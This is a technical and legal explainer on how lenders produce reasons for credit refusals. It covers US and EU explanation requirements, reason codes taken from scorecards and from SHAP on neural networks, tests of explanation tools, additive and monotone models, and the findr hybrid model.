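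The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation, adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The letter need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB thinks listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

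In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the CFPB also said that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by arguing that its technology is too complicated to understand, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Regulation B and the official comment still apply, and the comment makes no exception for complex models, so lenders have the same duty as before. However, they no longer have the agency's written view of how that duty applies to a neural network.

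The law on unequal outcomes has changed more. US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact. A neutral rule has a disparate impact if it harms a protected group more and the lender could meet the same business need in a less harmful way. For decades Regulation B recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed the test and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*).

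The revised rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-housing groups and two companies that help lenders test models for bias had already sued, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it remains in force as of December 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and predicts that the losing side will appeal.

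Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally. A separate law, the Fair Housing Act, covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. A low adverse impact ratio can therefore expose a mortgage lender to a claim that a card issuer no longer faces under Regulation B.

### What EU law requires

Applicants in the EU rely mainly on its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse someone a loan. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the restrictions can apply to a credit agency even when a bank makes the final decision.

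In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither the formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the firm's.

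The Court's suggestion works as well for a neural network as for a scorecard, because a lender can rerun either model on altered data. Just publishing a scorecard's coefficients would not satisfy the Court.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. The law firm William Fry reports that this classification applies whatever else the system does. Suppliers of these systems must manage their risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. A private lender's system that is already in use by then is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly.

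Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The amendment did not change Article 86, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that the right has no practical effect before then.

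It is also unclear whether the Act covers logistic regression. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) were meant to settle such questions. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the guidelines exclude systems for improving mathematical optimisation and mention linear and logistic regression as examples. Banks have welcomed this as an exemption for their scorecards.

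*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that the exclusion covers regression only when its purpose is to improve optimisation. This reading seems more natural, since a scorecard predicts how people will behave. If the banks are right, though, the Act gives lenders a reason to keep linear models that is unrelated to how well those models explain a refusal.

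### Reading the reasons off a scorecard

Under the CFPB's comment, a lender can choose reasons from a scorecard by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The comment also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Take the linear model log-odds = −2 + 0.8u + 0.6m, where u is utilisation and m is missed payments, and the applicant with u = 1 and m = 2. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a PD above 20%. If 20 points double the odds, one unit of log-odds is worth 20 / log 2, or about 29 points, so

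points lost on input j = 29 × bⱼ × (xⱼ − comparison value of xⱼ)

Suppose also that people who only just pass have average utilisation (u = 0) but more missed payments than average (m = 1). Their PD is just under 20%.

| Comparison | Points lost on utilisation | Points lost on missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (0, 0) | 23 | 35 | Missed payments |
| Applicants who just passed (0, 1) | 23 | 17 | Utilisation |

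Both rows are exact, and each follows a method the CFPB accepts, but the top reason differs between them. The points in the second row add up to 40, which is how far the applicant fell short of those who just passed. A letter could list both factors here, but when a model has 20 inputs and the letter gives four reasons, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

The formula also gives the SHAP values for a linear model when the comparison group is the background, so a lender with a scorecard gains nothing by running SHAP.

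### Reasons from a neural network

A neural network does not assign points to each factor. When the baseline is the average borrower, the small network's SHAP values for this applicant rank missed payments first, at 1.8 against 1.2 for the other input. When the baseline is a borrower who just passed, each input adds 0.6 if it is added first and 1.8 if it is added second, so both have a SHAP value of 1.2, the average of the two. Random variation between SHAP runs could then determine which reason is listed first.

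This applicant and the borderline one differ by 2.4, and half of that difference comes from the network's second node, which responds only when utilisation and missed payments are both high. An applicant whose letter lists the two factors separately won't learn from it about this combination.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) discusses whether letters explaining a refusal should name combinations of factors. In its example, a model counts late mortgage payments much more heavily against a borrower who owes $200,000 than against one who owes $50,000. If the lender named this combination, the borrower might fall behind on other debts by trying to pay down the mortgage faster. Leaving it out makes the letter simpler but less accurate.

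The CFPB's two methods rely on a separate score for each factor. A neural network doesn't produce these scores, so a lender using SHAP can't check directly that its reasons are "substantially similar" to those from an accepted method. The lender has to test the explanation tool in some other way.

### Tests of explanation tools

FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, ran such tests on tools from seven companies and on free ones including SHAP and LIME. They applied the tools to four credit-card models, ranging from a logistic regression with more than 40 inputs to a neural network with several hundred.

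The researchers measured fidelity by changing the inputs that a tool named as reasons for refusal and recording how much the predictions moved. They compared this with the effect of changing random inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the named ones. The inputs named by the best tools had the larger effect, while those named by the worst had less effect than other inputs and sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction.

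The best tools generally did well on both simple and complex models. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on the complex models, so choosing a poor tool does more damage there. FinRegLab's overview describes this gap without giving the measurements, which are in a longer white paper. Many tools based on SHAP did well, but some did not, probably because they implemented SHAP or sampled the data differently.

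Tools with high fidelity also tended to agree with one another, though less so on complex models. Combining related inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, into a single "delinquency" reason substantially improved agreement. Grouping also makes the reasons more informative, because in a model with hundreds of inputs, any four may account for little of the refusal, while four groups can account for much more.

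Lenders have also used explanations to look for models with smaller gaps between groups, which US lawyers call less discriminatory alternatives. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested whether this works. The companies in the study listed the ten inputs that contributed most to group disparities, and two of their proposals were to drop the inputs that contributed most. Dropping them did not produce fairer models, and it often made predictions much less accurate. One likely reason the models were no fairer is that the remaining inputs carried much of the same information.

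Automated searches worked better. The researchers' own method trained a model to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and the difference between groups, then varied the weight to produce a range of models. In FinRegLab's chart of the results, the AUC axis runs only from 0.855 to 0.870, while the adverse impact ratio axis runs from 0.72 to 0.80, so lenders could narrow the gap noticeably without losing much accuracy. Knowing exactly why a model treats groups differently was neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing the difference.

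### Additive models

Some nonlinear models don't need a separate explanation tool. A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient in logistic regression with a curve:

log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The algorithm learns the shape of each curve from past loans. A binned scorecard is a version of this model in which the curves are steps. In a neural additive model, each curve is a small neural network that receives only one input. The curves can take any shape, but an input's contribution never depends on the other inputs, so the lender can calculate the reasons as it does with a scorecard, by subtracting each curve's average value in the comparison group from its value for the applicant.

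A purely additive model can't capture interactions. Some versions therefore add a limited number of terms with two inputs each:

log-odds = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The second sum covers only pairs of inputs that the analyst or the algorithm has selected. With 20 inputs, it might include ten of the 190 possible pairs. No term combines three inputs, and the lender can inspect each pair's term as a coloured grid.

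The earlier model with the product term, log-odds = −2 + 0.8u + 0.6m + 0.5um, has this form. For the applicant with u = 1 and m = 2, utilisation contributes 0.8, missed payments 1.2 and their combination 1.0, relative to the average borrower. SHAP would divide the 1.0 equally between the two inputs, but this lender can list the combination as a separate reason.

The combination's contribution still depends on the point of comparison. When the applicant is compared with a borrower who just passed, at (0, 1), utilisation contributes 1.3, missed payments 0.6 and the combination 0.5. The model and the applicant are the same, but part of what was attributed to the combination is now attributed to utilisation.

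### Monotonicity constraints

A lender can also constrain a model so that predicted risk never falls as an input gets worse, as Singh and Castillo did with CatBoost. In boosted trees, the algorithm rejects any split that would break this rule. In an additive model, the curve for a constrained input can only rise or stay level as that input gets worse.

The product-term model violates the rule for people with very few missed payments. Its log-odds change by 0.8 + 0.5m for each unit of utilisation, which is negative when m is below −1.6, so using more credit would lower these people's predicted risk. The small network always satisfies the rule because all the weights on its inputs and nodes are positive.

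The constraint guarantees that improving an input won't count against the applicant. It doesn't make the model readable, since a constrained ensemble can still have hundreds of trees. It can also remove a real pattern. In the Give Me Some Credit data, borrowers with almost no utilisation became delinquent more often than those who used slightly more. A model whose predicted risk can only rise with utilisation has to treat these groups as equally risky, which understates the first group's risk and overstates the second's. However, applicants in the first group wouldn't receive a letter implying that they should borrow more.

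### A linear model with a neural remainder

Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, keep the coefficients of logistic regression and add a neural network for whatever they miss:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d + r(x)

Here r(x) is the network's output. Without a constraint, the network could also learn linear effects, and the coefficients would then mean little. For example, a true effect of 0.8u might appear as a coefficient of 0.5, with the remaining 0.3u in the network. To prevent this, findr removes the part of the network's internal outputs that a linear regression on the inputs could predict.

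Suppose three borrowers have u = 0, 1 and 2, and the network computes u², giving 0, 1 and 4. The best-fitting straight line through these values is 2u − 1/3. Subtracting it leaves remainders of 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, which average zero and are uncorrelated with u. The network term keeps these remainders, and the slope of 2 goes into the coefficient on u.

The researchers compared findr with logistic regression and an unrestricted network on eight public credit datasets. The next table gives the AUCs and two checks on the coefficients. "Linear share" is the proportion of the variation in log-odds that comes from the linear part. The researchers also moved each input in the direction that its coefficient associates with higher risk, and counted how often the full model's predicted risk fell instead. The last column gives the result for the input where this happened most often.

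| Data | Logistic | Network | findr | Linear share | Wrong direction, worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 40% | 22% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 53% | 47% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 75% | 43% |
| Vehicle loans | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 81% | 20% |
| MyHome loans | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.616 | 94% | 0.4% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.587 | 95% | 4% |
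| South German Credit | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 96% | 16% |
| Thomas loans | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.597 | 98% | 5% |

On six of the datasets, findr was at most 0.010 more accurate than logistic regression. On the other two, where the coefficients explain least, it achieved nearly all of the network's gain. In the Taiwan data, the sign of the worst coefficient is right only slightly more than half the time, so a refused cardholder who relied on it could easily make their score worse. That input may have little effect on anyone's score, but the study doesn't show whether it does, because it reports only the best and worst inputs.

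The researchers also found that using the linear part alone would change 8% of decisions on the Taiwan data and none on UK Credit. However, they used a 50% cut-off, and only 4% of UK Credit borrowers defaulted, so almost everyone would have a PD below 50% with or without the network. A lender with a realistic cut-off would probably find more disagreement.

The large gain on Give Me Some Credit mostly reflects a weak baseline, a logistic regression that used numeric inputs without binning. Zhang and colleagues' binned version, which is an additive model, reached 0.83 on the same data. Their test differed in other ways, but the result suggests that fitting a separate curve for each input can provide most of the gain, and that a lender may not need a network to get it.

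For group outcomes, the researchers compared people aged 25 or under with older people. They penalised the distance between the two groups' probabilities of default (PDs), separately for defaulters and repayers. For groups of equal size, this distance is the average difference between people of the same rank when each group is sorted by PD. If three young repayers have PDs of 10%, 20% and 30%, and three older ones have 5%, 10% and 30%, the differences are 5, 10 and 0 percentage points, so the distance is 5 points.

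With a light penalty, findr's AUC stayed at 0.774 on the Taiwan data and fell only to 0.849 on Give Me Some Credit. On the vehicle loans, the same penalty reduced findr's AUC to 0.611 and the unrestricted network's to 0.500, which is no better than random guessing. A penalty ten times as heavy cut findr's AUC on the Taiwan data to 0.665, well below that of unpenalized logistic regression.

On the two datasets with strong nonlinear patterns, findr and the network predicted more accurately than logistic regression at the same gap between age groups. The three models performed about equally on most of the other datasets. Logistic regression did better on South German Credit, but that test set has only about 38 people aged 25 or under.

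### Objections to exact explanations

An exact explanation can still be hard to understand. A boosted ensemble's list of trees describes exactly how it works, but nobody can read it. An additive model with 79 inputs and 20 pairs has 99 curves and grids, which a customer is unlikely to find much easier. But the additive form lets a lender pick out the few terms that mattered to one person without approximating anything.

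Correlated inputs can make an explanation misleading even when the contributions are exact. Suppose the two overlapping inquiry counts in the FICO data together add 0.5 to an applicant's log-odds. One version of the model might assign 0.25 to each count, and another might assign 0.7 to the first and −0.2 to the second. The predictions are almost the same, but in the second version the first count appears as a serious problem and the second as a point in the applicant's favour. Grouping the two counts under "recent inquiries" gives 0.5 in either version.

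Exact reasons also don't always tell applicants what to change. Nobody can undo a missed payment or quickly lengthen their time at an address. In the scorecard example, the applicant at (1, 2) might read "credit utilisation" in the letter and bring it down to the average. Their PD would then be 31%, and the lender would refuse them again. To get below 20% with the same missed payments, they would need u = −0.73, which is lower utilisation than about three-quarters of borrowers have if the input is normally distributed. The lender could calculate this target with one line of algebra from a scorecard, or find it by trying different values in a network, but the CFPB's comment does not require the lender to tell the applicant.
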